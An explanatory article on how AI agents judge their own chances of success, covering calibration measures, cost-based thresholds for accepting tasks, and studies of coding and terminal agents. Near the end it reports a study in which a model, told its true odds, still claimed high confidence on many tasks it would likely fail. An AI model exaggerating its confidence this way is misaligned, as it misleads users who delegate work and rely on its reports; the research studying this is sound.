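# How AI agents judge their own chances of success, and why it matters for autonomous action and resource acquisition

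## What it means for an agent to assess its own chances

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps. It calls tools, such as a code interpreter or a search engine, reads the results and uses them to choose its next action. Developers give agents software repairs, research and other work in which the agent may have to decide for itself whether to take on a job, how much to spend on it and when to stop. These decisions depend on the agent's estimate of whether it will succeed, called its self-assessment. Researchers usually obtain this estimate by asking the agent for a percentage, called its stated confidence.

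One of the simplest cases is deciding whether to accept paid work when failure costs money. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) had language models act as freelance programmers. Each model was offered nine contracts in sequence, each for one Python function. Before accepting or declining a contract, the model estimated its chance of success from 0% to 100%. If it accepted, it had one attempt, earning a dollar if the code passed every test and losing a dollar if it failed any. The researchers chose the tasks so that, on average, the model could do half of them. Accepting all nine would therefore earn nothing on average, as would declining them all, so a model could expect to profit only by telling which tasks it could do. With perfect foresight, it would accept only those tasks and earn an average of 50 cents per offer, or $4.50 in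 total.

A resource is any means that an agent can put to further use: money, computing time, access to a system. The contractor stands to gain money, but it has to commit something before it learns the outcome. Barkan and colleagues point to explicit costs and to opportunity costs, since an agent busy with a hopeless job is not doing a feasible one. The explicit cost need not be a fine. In another of their experiments each agent had 70 tool calls to spend on a software repair, and an agent that carries out a cyberattack on someone's instructions risks detection if an action fails. Accepting a task is in this sense a purchase, and stated confidence is the buyer's guess at whether the goods will arrive. How high the guess must be before the purchase makes sense depends on the reward and the penalty. (The contractor is an agent only in a thin sense, because it writes each function in one pass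 without tools. The repair with dozens of tool calls is the fuller case.)

Psychologists class such judgements as metacognition. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes metacognition as a loop of monitoring and control, in which a system assesses part of its own processing and uses the result to regulate what it does next. An agent that gives itself a 30% chance of fulfilling a contract is monitoring, and it exercises control if it turns the contract down for that reason. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) also treats predicting one's own performance as monitoring. Using these terms leaves open whether a model observes anything about itself. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) treats a model's ratings of itself purely as signals, judged by how well they predict failure. Someone deciding whether to hand over a task needs only ratings that predict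 failure well.

### Before, during and after the task

An agent can estimate its chances before, during or after a task, with different information each time. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran coding agents on repairs to real software and asked for a probability of success at all three stages. Before the task, the estimating agent could read the problem report and the code but could not run or change anything. During the task, it saw the record of the work so far at the quarter, half and three-quarter points. Afterwards, it examined the finished patch. In the paper's opening example, the patch for a fault in a login service failed, although the estimates had risen from 72% before the task to 78% during it and 92% afterwards.

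An agent's confidence before a task matters for deciding whether to start, and its confidence during the task matters for deciding whether to continue, stop or call in a person. Afterward, its confidence that it succeeded can help an overseer decide which results to accept and which to have someone check.

In a self-assessment, the agent estimating the odds may be separate from the one doing the work. Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate agent built on the same model as the worker, whereas Barkan and colleagues asked the working model directly. A separate agent has the worker's abilities but only the part of the worker's history that the researchers show it. An estimate meant to be made in advance may also come after the fact, because a model that reasons at length before it replies can solve a short programming task in hidden text and then report its odds. Barkan and colleagues therefore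 set the reasoning budget to zero for the contracts.

The correct estimate also depends on when the agent makes it. Language models produce their output partly at random, so an agent may fix a bug on one attempt and fail on the next. If it succeeds on 70% of attempts, the best forecast before an attempt is 70%. Once a patch exists, it either works or does not, so the ideal confidence is 100% or 0%. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, call agreement with the long-run success rate "capability calibration" and agreement with the single result "response calibration". They prove that the expected squared errors under the two standards differ by the variance of the result, which is μ(1 − μ) for a success probability μ, or 0.21 for the 70% bug. Even a perfect advance forecast therefore has an average squared error of 0.21 when scored against single attempts,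 and an experimenter who runs each task once cannot separate this unavoidable error from the agent's ignorance of its own chances.

### From knowing an answer to succeeding at a task

The research behind these experiments began with factual questions. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic, defined two quantities. P(True) is the probability a model gives to a proposed answer being correct, which is after-the-fact confidence. P(IK), short for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, estimated before any answer is proposed. To train a predictor of P(IK), the researchers sampled 30 of the model's answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right, the question went into the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know", and the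 model learned to predict the label through a small extra output layer. The prediction depended on information in the prompt as well as on what the model had memorised. For an obscure question about a state's rodeo hall of fame, P(IK) rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included an encyclopedia article with the answer.

A high P(IK) might mean only that a question is easy for any model. Kadavath and colleagues checked this with two models of the same size but different training data, using trivia questions that only one of them could answer. Each model gave a higher P(IK) to the questions it could answer than to those only the other could answer, but the gap was about six percentage points, so P(IK) reflected some knowledge specific to the model, but not much. The contract results are open to the same doubt, because the pool consisted of 271 tasks that every model in the original line-up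 had solved and 193 that every one had failed. A model could therefore have profited just by recognising what is hard for models in general.

In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. The predictions tracked accuracy on questions similar to the training data, but on less similar questions they tracked consistency, meaning how strongly the model favoured one option, right or wrong. On those questions, a model that reliably picks the same wrong option would appear confident.

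Kaddour and colleagues carried P(IK) over to agents as P(IS), the "probability that I succeed":

P(IS) = P(an agent built on model M succeeds at task t | information I)

Here I stands for whatever the estimating agent can see at that moment, from the bare task description to the finished patch. P(IK) concerns whether a model knows something, such as the capital of France. P(IS) concerns whether a sequence of file edits, commands and test runs will fix the bug, which depends on more than knowing the relevant facts. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that tools can return noisy or outdated results, and that a model cannot learn by introspection how often they do.

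Multiplying an agent's confidence in each step also fails to give P(IS), because the separate numbers don't capture how the steps depend on each other. Lin and colleagues illustrate this with a task of two steps, both of which must succeed. If each step succeeds when the same fair coin lands heads, 50% confidence in each is correct and the product is 25%, but the task succeeds half the time. If step two instead succeeds only on tails, the confidence in each step is still correct and the product is the same, but the task never succeeds. Agents' ability to notice a failed step and retry it further complicates the calculation. Methods made for single answers therefore do not transfer directly, and most research on uncertainty in language models still concerns single questions, according to *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026).

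### Measuring the accuracy of an estimate

Take N tasks. Write pᵢ for the agent's stated confidence on task i, and let yᵢ be 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The base rate b is the share of successes. An agent is calibrated if its percentages match frequencies: of the tasks to which it gives 70%, about 70% succeed. Formally,

P(y = 1 | p = c) = c, for every value c that the agent uses.

Overconfidence is the amount by which the average estimate exceeds the base rate:

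overconfidence = (1/N) Σ pᵢ − b

An average can hide errors that cancel, with some tasks rated too high and others too low. The expected calibration error (ECE) avoids this by sorting the estimates into bins of similar confidence, taking the gap within each bin and averaging the gaps in proportion to bin size:

ECE = Σ (tasks in bin / N) × |share of successes in bin − mean confidence in bin|

Discrimination is the ability to give higher confidence to tasks that will succeed than to tasks that will fail. The usual measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half:

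AUROC = P(p of a success > p of a failure) + ½ P(tie)

Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the estimates, so an agent could halve every estimate without changing its score.

The Brier score is the mean squared error, and lower is better:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

An agent that always states 50% scores 0.25. The score is "strictly proper", which means that an agent gets its best expected score only by stating the probability it actually holds. Murphy showed in 1973 that the score equals the calibration error (squared here) minus the resolution plus b(1 − b). The resolution is the credit for separating likely from unlikely successes, and b(1 − b) depends only on the tasks.

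To see how the measures behave, suppose three agents each attempt ten tasks and succeed at five. Agent A estimates its chance of success at 50% on every task. Agent B estimates 90% on the tasks where it will succeed and 80% on those where it will fail. Agent C estimates 90% on every task.

| | Confidence on successes | Confidence on failures | Overconfidence | AUROC | ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
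| Agent A | 50% | 50% | 0 points | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Agent B | 90% | 80% | 35 points | 1 | 0.45 | 0.325 |
| Agent C | 90% | 90% | 40 points | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 |

Agent A is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts are useless for choosing between tasks. Lin and colleagues point out that a constant forecast equal to the base rate is always calibrated. Agent B ranks the tasks perfectly, but its forecasts average 85% when the base rate is 50%. An agent can therefore have good calibration or good discrimination without the other, and Agent C has neither.

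The table also shows why one measure is not enough. C has a slightly better ECE than B, although C's estimates contain no information about which tasks will succeed. B's ECE also depends on the choice of bins, and it falls from 0.45 to 0.35 if 80% and 90% are put into one bin. Calibration depends on the set of tasks as well as the agent. If the same Agent A were given a harder batch and succeeded at only two of ten tasks, its 50% estimate would be 30 points too high.

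If all three agents are offered the dollar contracts, B and C take their own estimates at face value, accept every contract, win five dollars and lose five. A expects to break even on each contract, and it breaks even overall whether it accepts them all or declines them all. All three earn nothing, but they need different remedies. B needs only a record of past outcomes. The record shows that B succeeded when it said 90% and failed when it said 80%, so B should accept only contracts where its estimate is above, say, 85%, which would earn it five dollars. This is recalibration, which means using data on results to correct stated confidence or the threshold applied to it. Recalibrating C turns its 90% into 50%, which makes it the same as A. Recalibration can't help either agent further, because each gives every task the same estimate, and any rule that converts one number into another would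 still leave every task with the same estimate. A and C need new information about the tasks.

In *Do LLMs know what they're capable of?*, a companion post to their paper, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) separate the effects of overconfidence and discrimination. They set the acceptance threshold based on a model's actual record, which removes the effect of overconfidence, and attribute the remaining profit to discrimination.

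Real agents show the same split. When GPT-5.2-Codex judged its own finished patches in the study by Kaddour and colleagues, its AUROC was 0.58 and its ECE was 0.42. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from stated confidence to observed success, cut the ECE to 0.01. The curve keeps the estimates in the same order, so the ranking remained weak. Telling the model to look for bugs first lowered its confidence by nearly the same amount on good and bad patches, and did not improve the ranking. With Claude Opus 4.5, the same instruction lowered confidence twice as much on bad patches as on good ones, and AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.64. The search for bugs seems to have given the model new information, though with 100 tasks the difference could be chance (p = 0.09).

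The predictor that Kadavath and colleagues trained on trivia had the opposite problem when tested on arithmetic. It ranked the problems well, with an AUROC of 0.928, but its Brier score was 0.194. Adding arithmetic and other tasks to its training raised the AUROC only to 0.987 but cut the Brier score to 0.042, so most of the original error came from miscalibrated probabilities.

When a model's confidence ratings rank its answers poorly, asking it to rate something else sometimes helps. Bhattacharyya and colleagues had 12 models rate themselves after each answer on several ten-point scales, across 38 kinds of task. Ratings of effort or ability often separated right answers from wrong ones better than ratings of confidence did, and the best single scale improved AUROC by roughly 7 to 10 points on average. They identified the best scale from the same results, so a user who had to choose one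 beforehand should probably expect a smaller improvement.

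## When a belief about success justifies accepting a task

In the dollar contracts, a failure cost as much as a success paid, so an agent could expect to gain from any contract it was more likely than not to fulfil. Most work pays less evenly. Barkan and colleagues cover the general case with a model in which success earns a reward r, failure costs c, and declining leaves the agent where it was. If the agent succeeds with probability p, accepting brings an expected profit of

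pr − (1 − p)c

The agent should accept when this is above zero. Collecting the terms in p gives p(r + c) > c, and so

p > c / (r + c)

The fraction on the right is the decision threshold, the confidence above which accepting makes sense. It depends only on the ratio of cost to reward, so a contract that pays $1 and risks $9 calls for the same confidence as one that pays $1,000 and risks $9,000. As failure becomes more expensive, the threshold climbs towards certainty:

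| Cost of failure, for a reward of 1 | Decision threshold |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 99 | 99% |

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived this rule for classifiers, which are programs that sort cases into classes, and noted that the best action need not match the more likely outcome. A bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate, because fraud would cost it so much. For the same reason, an agent can be right to decline a task it would probably complete or, when failure would do little harm, to attempt one it would probably fail.

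Declining may also be worth something, because the agent could do another job instead. If that job has an expected profit of v, the agent should accept the first one only when pr − (1 − p)c exceeds v, which raises the threshold to (c + v)/(r + c). Elkan warns that people easily miscount such opportunity costs by measuring them from different baselines. Suppose a contract earns a dollar if it succeeds and loses a dollar if it fails. Counting the dollar both as the reward for accepting a feasible contract and as a cost of declining it wrongly lowers the threshold from one half to one third.

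Often the agent can instead hand the decision to a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) show in *Act or Escalate?* that the agent should then act when p exceeds 1 − (cost of the person's labour / cost of an error). If an error costs four times as much as the labour, the threshold is 75%. This is equivalent to the contract rule. A correct action saves one unit of labour, and a wrong one loses a net three units, because the error costs four and handing over would have cost one.

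One can also choose the threshold first and set the payoffs to match. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) scores a model's answers to factual questions this way. With a threshold of τ, a correct answer earns 1 − τ, a wrong one loses τ and abstaining earns nothing, so an answer with probability p of being correct has an expected score of p − τ. At τ = 0.85, a correct answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85. The paper cautions that such a rule gives the model a reason to abstain when it is unsure, but not an estimate of how likely it is to be right.

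### What a wrong estimate costs

An agent can apply the rule correctly and still lose money, because it has only its own estimate of p. If a contract pays 1 for success and costs 9 for failure, the threshold is 0.9. An agent that estimates its chance of success at 95% accepts, expecting to gain 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5. If its true chance is 60%, its average return is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 9 = −3.

The agent's forecast is too high by (r + c) times the error in its confidence, here 10 × 0.35 = 3.5. If r and c were both 1, the same error would make the agent expect 0.9 when it would earn 0.2 on average. Accepting would still be right, because the agent's 95% estimate and the true 60% chance are both above the 50% threshold. An error in confidence changes the decision only when the estimate and the true chance fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

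When the agent's estimate and the true probability fall on opposite sides of the threshold, the agent loses (r + c) times the distance between the true probability and the threshold, where r is the reward for success and c is the loss from failure. This holds whether it wrongly accepts or wrongly declines. If the threshold is high, the true probability can be much further below it than above it. With a threshold of 0.9 and a reward of 1, the worst mistaken refusal forgoes a certain reward of 1, while the worst mistaken acceptance incurs a certain loss of 9. Overconfidence can therefore do more damage than underconfidence when the loss from failure exceeds the reward for success, and less when it is smaller.

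DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that when an agent's estimates are all too high or all too low by the same amount, its expected cost rises with the size of that bias, because the bias shifts the threshold the agent effectively applies. An agent that overestimates every probability of success by 35 percentage points and requires an estimate of 90% accepts any task whose true probability is above 55%.

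### Profit over many contracts

To find what an agent earns from a stream of offers, Barkan and colleagues divide the tasks into those it would solve and those it would not. Let f be the share it would solve, which is the base rate written as b earlier. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of solvable tasks that the agent accepts, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unsolvable tasks that it accepts. A fraction f × TPR of all offers then ends in a reward and a fraction (1 − f) × FPR ends in a loss, so the expected profit per offer is

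r·f·TPR − c·(1 − f)·FPR

Suppose half of all offered tasks are solvable, and an agent accepts 60% of the tasks it can do and 40% of those it can't. If each success earns $1 and each failure costs $1, the agent earns an average of $0.30 − $0.20 = $0.10 per offer. If each failure costs $9 instead, the agent loses an average of $1.50 per offer by making the same choices.

An agent that states percentages has a different TPR and FPR at each threshold. With a very strict threshold, it accepts almost nothing, and both rates are near zero. As the threshold falls, the agent accepts more tasks, both solvable and unsolvable. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots TPR against FPR for every threshold, and the area beneath it is the AUROC. *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* (Provost and Fawcett) explains how to read the graph, and its explanation applies directly to contracts.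 An agent in the bottom left corner declines every task, one in the top right accepts every task, and one in the top left accepts exactly the tasks it can do. An agent on the diagonal from bottom left to top right accepts solvable and unsolvable tasks at the same rate, as it would by tossing a coin.

The curve shows which combinations of TPR and FPR the agent can reach, and the payoffs determine which is best. The profit formula can be rewritten as

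r·f × (TPR − s × FPR), where s = c(1 − f) / (r·f)

All points on a straight line of slope s therefore give the same profit, and higher lines give more. The best threshold is at the point where the highest such line touches the curve. If unsolvable tasks are five times as common as solvable ones and r = c, the slope is 5. Lowering the threshold then raises profit only while each extra percentage point of FPR brings more than five points of TPR. Changing the payoffs doesn't change the curve, so someone who has measured it once can find the best threshold for new payoffs without retesting the agent.

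### Taking estimates at face value or correcting them

Barkan and colleagues compared two ways of choosing the threshold. In the direct approach, they accepted every task for which the model's stated confidence exceeded c/(r + c), as an agent acting on its own beliefs would. In the recalibrated approach, they used the model's results to find the threshold that earned the most. A user with records of an agent's past work could do something similar, as could an agent that learned from its own results. Barkan and colleagues also suggest that future models might correct their overconfidence if their training data includes research on it.

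The researchers tested 15 models, five each from the Llama, GPT and Claude families, on single Python functions. Each model estimated its chance of solving each task and, separately, attempted the task once. Because a stronger model would otherwise earn more just by solving more tasks, they weighted each model's solved and unsolved tasks equally, which set f at one half for every model. Any remaining difference in profit had to come from how the models chose between tasks.

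With r = c = 1, the direct approach accepts any contract with an estimated chance of success above 50%. GPT-4.1 was so overconfident that it accepted every contract, failed on half of them, and earned about 0. The best threshold on its actual record was 0.97, which raised its profit to about 0.1 per offer, while perfect self-knowledge would have earned 0.5. With these payoffs, profit is half the difference between TPR and FPR, so even at its best threshold GPT-4.1 accepted solvable contracts only about 20 percentage points more often than unsolvable ones.

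As a group, the other models also beat chance only after recalibration. Newer and more capable models were no better at choosing contracts. Llama 3 70B, the least capable model in the set, had the highest expected profit, which Barkan and colleagues attribute to it being less overconfident than the others.

The gap between 0.1 and 0.5 may overstate how poorly GPT-4.1 judges its own chances of success. Barkan and colleagues had no human results for comparison, and they acknowledge that easy and hard tasks in this collection may be intrinsically difficult to tell apart. The 0.5 figure also assumes that the agent could predict every outcome. If success depends partly on luck, even an agent that knew every probability exactly would earn less.

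The recalibrated figure is also optimistic because the researchers chose the threshold using the same results they scored it on. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2011), in *Threshold Choice Methods*, call the expected loss under such ideal thresholds an optimistic and unrealistic bound. A user would have to set the threshold using past tasks, and it might not work as well on new ones.

They also prove that if every weighting of the two kinds of error is equally likely, the expected loss from taking estimates at face value equals the Brier score. With the ideal threshold for each weighting, the expected loss is only the part of the Brier score that miscalibration doesn't cause. Which of two agents is better can therefore depend on whether anyone corrects their estimates. In one of their examples, a classifier with an AUROC of 0.79 had a higher loss than one with 0.67 when they took both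 sets of scores at face value (0.328 against 0.231), because its scores were badly calibrated. When they used the scores only to rank the cases and set the cut-off by rank, the classifier with the higher AUROC had the lower loss (0.188 against 0.248).

### Why recalibration helps only in a middle range

When Barkan and colleagues varied the share of solvable tasks, recalibrated models did significantly better than chance only within a fairly narrow middle range. This is because an agent with no self-knowledge can already do well at the extremes, by declining every task when it can do almost none of them and accepting every task when it can do almost all of them. Self-assessment is useful only if it produces better results than both of these policies.

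The agent that accepts 60% of solvable tasks and 40% of unsolvable ones shows how narrow the range can be. On dollar contracts its profits per offer are:

| Share of tasks it can do | Choosing by confidence | Declining all | Accepting all | Perfect self-knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.20 | 0 | −0.60 | 0.20 |
| 40% | 0 | 0 | −0.20 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
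| 80% | 0.40 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

Choosing tasks by confidence beats accepting or declining all of them only when the agent can do between 40% and 60% of the tasks. If it can do only 20%, unsolvable tasks are so numerous that they still make up most of what it accepts. At 80%, it declines too many tasks that it could have done. A real agent can move its threshold, which widens the range somewhat, but as the mix of tasks becomes more extreme, its best point on the ROC curve still moves towards accepting everything or declining everything. Better discrimination between solvable and unsolvable tasks widens the range much more. An agent that accepted 90% of solvable tasks and 10% of unsolvable ones would gain from choosing whenever it could do between 10% and 90% of the tasks.

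Larger penalties for failure move the range upwards. If the penalty is nine times the reward, the 60/40 agent gains from its self-assessment only when it can do between about 86% and 93% of the tasks. Below that range, it should decline everything. Weak self-knowledge is therefore of little use to an agent considering risky actions that it usually fails at, even after its overconfidence has been corrected.

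### When the assumptions fail

The threshold is only as accurate as the values of r and c used to calculate it. Provost and Fawcett observe that people seldom know the costs of errors or the mix of cases precisely, and that both may change while a system is in use. Costs can also differ between cases. In an example of Elkan's, a bank loses the full amount of a fraudulent card payment it approves and earns 2% of a legitimate one. Refusing a fraudulent payment gains the bank $20, while refusing a legitimate one loses it $20 by annoying the customer. The bank should therefore approve a $10 payment if it is at least 60% likely to be legitimate, but a $1,000 payment only if it is at least 96% likely to be. Similarly, when an agent repairs software, a failed change to a test page does less harm than a failed change to a payroll database.

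A change in the mix of tasks also undermines recalibration. Suppose past records show that an agent's "97%" meant an even chance of success when half of all tasks were solvable. If only a fifth of the new tasks are solvable, and the agent's confidence is distributed as before among solvable tasks and among unsolvable ones, then by Elkan's formula the same "97%" means a 20% chance. An agent that kept its old break-even threshold would now accept contracts that lose money on average.

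The model also treats each contract separately. Whether the outcomes are related doesn't affect the expected total profit, but it does affect the risk of a large loss. Suppose an agent takes ten contracts, each with a 95% chance of success, and earns 1 for each success and loses 9 for each failure. Its expected total is +5. If the failures are independent, the agent ends with a loss about 9% of the time, and that loss is usually 10. If all ten contracts depend on the same piece of software, which has a 5% chance of being broken, the expected total is still +5, but the agent has a 5% chance of losing 90. An agent with less than 90 to spend might run out of money before it can make up the loss on later contracts.

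For this reason an agent might sensibly ask for more than c/(r + c). Barkan and colleagues leave risk aversion out of the model, on the grounds that it hardly matters when the stakes are small compared with what the agent owns. The standard way to include it is to replace money with its utility, u, which rises more slowly as wealth w grows. The threshold then becomes

[u(w) − u(w − c)] / [u(w + r) − u(w − c)]

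With logarithmic utility, a common choice, an agent that owns 1,000 should accept a contract with r = 1 and c = 9 if its chance of success is at least about 90%, but an agent that owns 10 should require 96%. In the later contract experiment, where models made the decisions themselves, Barkan and colleagues inferred that every model was risk-averse.

The threshold also tacitly assumes that the agent bears the loss when it fails. If the agent collects a fee for being given the task while the user bears the loss, then c is zero for the agent, and so is its threshold. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, analyse this conflict as a repeated game. The agent reports high or low confidence, and the user either pays it a fee to do the task or does the task personally. Only the prospect of losing the user's trust restrains the agent from exaggerating. They prove that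 honest reporting is not an equilibrium in the two-round version. If the user believed every report was honest, they would attribute a failure after a high report to bad luck, so the agent could exaggerate without damaging its reputation.

Arghal and colleagues then put a language model in the agent's position and told it its true chance of success on each task. The model still claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail, which poor self-assessment can't explain. They estimate that the model's reporting habits, applied to the game, would eliminate 68% of what the user and agent could gain from delegation. Of that loss, 71% comes from information missing from the reports, which a user could not recover even by knowing exactly how the agent exaggerated.

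Finally, in the July 2025 study the models only supplied estimates and the researchers applied the threshold, so it did not test whether models can act on their own estimates, as an autonomous agent would need to. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let models choose whether to answer or abstain, and varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 times the reward for a right one. This raises the confidence needed to justify answering from 9% to 99%, yet the models' decisions barely changed. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that models also differ widely in the thresholds they apply by default. They told eight models how accurate a prediction was likely to be and estimated the accuracy at which each would act half the time and hand over the decision half the time. It was 53% for GPT-5-mini and above 100% for Llama 3.3 70B, so Llama would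 hand over most decisions however accurate the prediction.

On a set of very hard questions with penalties of 10 or more, Wang and colleagues decided when each model should abstain by applying the correct threshold to its stated confidence. All ten models in the comparison improved, with GPT-5-mini's average score, scaled by the penalty, rising from −0.54 to −0.09. But all ten still scored below the zero they would have received by never answering, because they remained too confident on questions they got wrong.

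## How accurate agents' predictions are before they start

An agent deciding whether to accept a task has only its in-advance confidence to go on, which is its estimate of success before it starts. Three studies measured how accurate this estimate is when models write single functions in one pass, repair large programs, or do jobs by typing commands into a terminal. Every model tested was overconfident. In the two studies of agents that work over many steps, average estimates exceeded success rates by 13 to 77 percentage points.

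### Single functions

Barkan and colleagues ran the largest of the three as the first experiment in their December 2025 paper. They used all 1,140 tasks in BigCodeBench, a collection of Python problems with automatic tests. They showed each model a problem and told it not to solve it, but to reply only with a percentage for its chance of success. They also told it that it might have to solve the problem later, that failing then would be a very costly mistake, and that it should consider its chances carefully. They chose this wording to encourage careful estimates without explicitly telling the models to avoid overconfidence. Separately, the same model attempted the task, and the researchers compared its estimate with the result.

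The researchers tested models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families and again switched off hidden reasoning, so the results reflect quick judgements. Time to think might not have helped much. When Barkan and colleagues later gave models repairs too long to solve in hidden reasoning, reasoning models predicted their success no more accurately than the others.

All the models overestimated their success rate. Most still did better than chance at giving higher confidence to the tasks they solved than to the tasks they failed. To see whether capability made a difference, the researchers ranked the models within each family by average score on four tests of programming and general knowledge. In the Claude family, overconfidence fell with every step up in capability, and AUROC tended to rise. The Llama and GPT families showed no trend in either. Claude's improvement started from a low level,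 however, and most Claude models still had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models.

### Repairs to real software

For a short function, a model starts with nearly everything it needs to judge the task, whereas the difficulty of repairing a large program depends partly on code it has not yet read. Kaddour and colleagues drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of changes to existing software that average 107 lines across four files. Agents built on GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted the tasks in runs of up to about 15 minutes.

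The advance estimates came from the separate agent described earlier, which used the same model as the worker. It could read the code, search the files and look through the history of past changes, but it could not run or change the code. The researchers wanted it to reason about the task's difficulty, and they feared that an agent allowed to try things out would anchor on its own half-finished solution.

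One task involved adding a new dark-mode option to a web browser. The estimating agent gave it a 45% chance and named the main risk, which was knowing the exact name of a setting inside the browser's engine without being able to look it up. The repair failed. Most estimates were less cautious:

| Model | Success rate | Mean estimate | AUROC | Brier score | Brier score of a constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
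| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.20 |

The last column gives the score of a forecaster who knows the model's overall success rate and states it for every task. All three models scored much worse than that, even though they had studied the code. Gemini's estimates were so close to 100% that they could barely distinguish one task from another. If Gemini had been offered these repairs as dollar contracts, it would have accepted nearly all of them and lost about 56 cents per contract.

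The AUROC values are much less certain than the overconfidence. The 95% interval runs from 0.50 to 0.75 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.49 to 0.78 for Claude Opus 4.5, so either model could be guessing or could be fairly good at telling which tasks it will solve. With 100 tasks and as few as 22 successes, there is too little data to determine which model ranks tasks best. *Last Step Matters* (2026) also found weak early signals in a different set-up, where the confidence agents stated during their work predicted failure poorly until they were close to finishing.

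### Jobs at the command line

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared two small models that can run on a consumer device with a far larger one. The small models, Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B, each have 9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers set during training. Tmax-9B is Qwen3.5-9B with further training for terminal work. The large model, GLM-5.2, has 744 billion parameters. The tasks, 100 from a collection called TBLite and 89 from the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1, included configuring systems, repairing code and processing data.

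These models had less information than the agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested. They saw the text of the task but not the computer on which they would carry it out. They gave their chance of success as a single number between 0 and 1, and the researchers averaged five replies per task. The researchers also collected up to 32 attempts at each task from each model, which measures the model's real chance of success far better than a single attempt does.

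| Model | Tasks | Success rate | Mean estimate | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | TBLite | 73% | 86% | 13 points |
| Tmax-9B | TBLite | 55% | 77% | 22 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | TBLite | 42% | 80% | 38 points |
| GLM-5.2 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 62% | 77% | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 32% | 56% | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 22% | 63% | 41 points |

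(The mean estimates here are the sum of the success rate and the overconfidence.)

All three models' average estimates fell on the harder second set by nearly as much as their success rates, so overconfidence grew by only two or three points. The estimates reflected differences in ability between the models much less well. On TBLite, the three average estimates are within nine points of each other, while the success rates span 31 points.

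The small model Qwen3.5-9B predicted its chances of success badly on one Terminal-Bench 2.1 task and quite well on another. On token-auth-websocket, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 both estimated an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. On mlflow-register, Qwen3.5-9B estimated 18% and succeeded once in 32 attempts, while GLM-5.2 estimated 96% and succeeded 29 times.

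### Whether more capable models judge themselves better

In *Blind Spots*, the largest model was the least overconfident. This may not mean that larger models are better at judging their chances, because a model that gets better at the tasks becomes less overconfident even if its estimates never change.

On TBLite, GLM-5.2 was 25 points less overconfident than Qwen3.5-9B, entirely because it succeeded more often. Its success rate was 31 points higher, but its average estimate was also 6 points higher, which offset part of that gain. If it had given Qwen3.5-9B's estimates, it would have been overconfident by 7 points instead of 13.

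In the extreme case, an agent gives itself a 99% chance of success on every task. It is overconfident by 77 points when it succeeds at 22% of its tasks and by only 9 points when it succeeds at 90%, even though it is no better at judging its own chances. This improvement is useful when failures cause small losses, because accepting every task is then a good policy. When failures cause large losses, the agent remains dangerous. If a failure loses 50 times the reward for success, an agent that states 99% confidence but succeeds 90% of the time expects to gain about half the reward per contract, but loses about four times the reward on average.

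An agent's success rate also limits how overconfident it can be. Gemini 3 Pro, which succeeded 22% of the time, could have been overconfident by at most 78 percentage points, while the limit for GLM-5.2 on TBLite was 27. This explains some of the difference between the two studies, and comparisons of overconfidence across sets of tasks mean little without the success rates.

The Brier score has a similar weakness because it includes the term b(1 − b), which shrinks as the base rate b moves away from one half. GLM-5.2 scored 0.21 on TBLite, against 0.30 to 0.40 for the small models, but it would have scored 0.20 by stating 73% for every task. Suvarna and colleagues don't report AUROC, which would have shown whether the large model was also better at ranking tasks.

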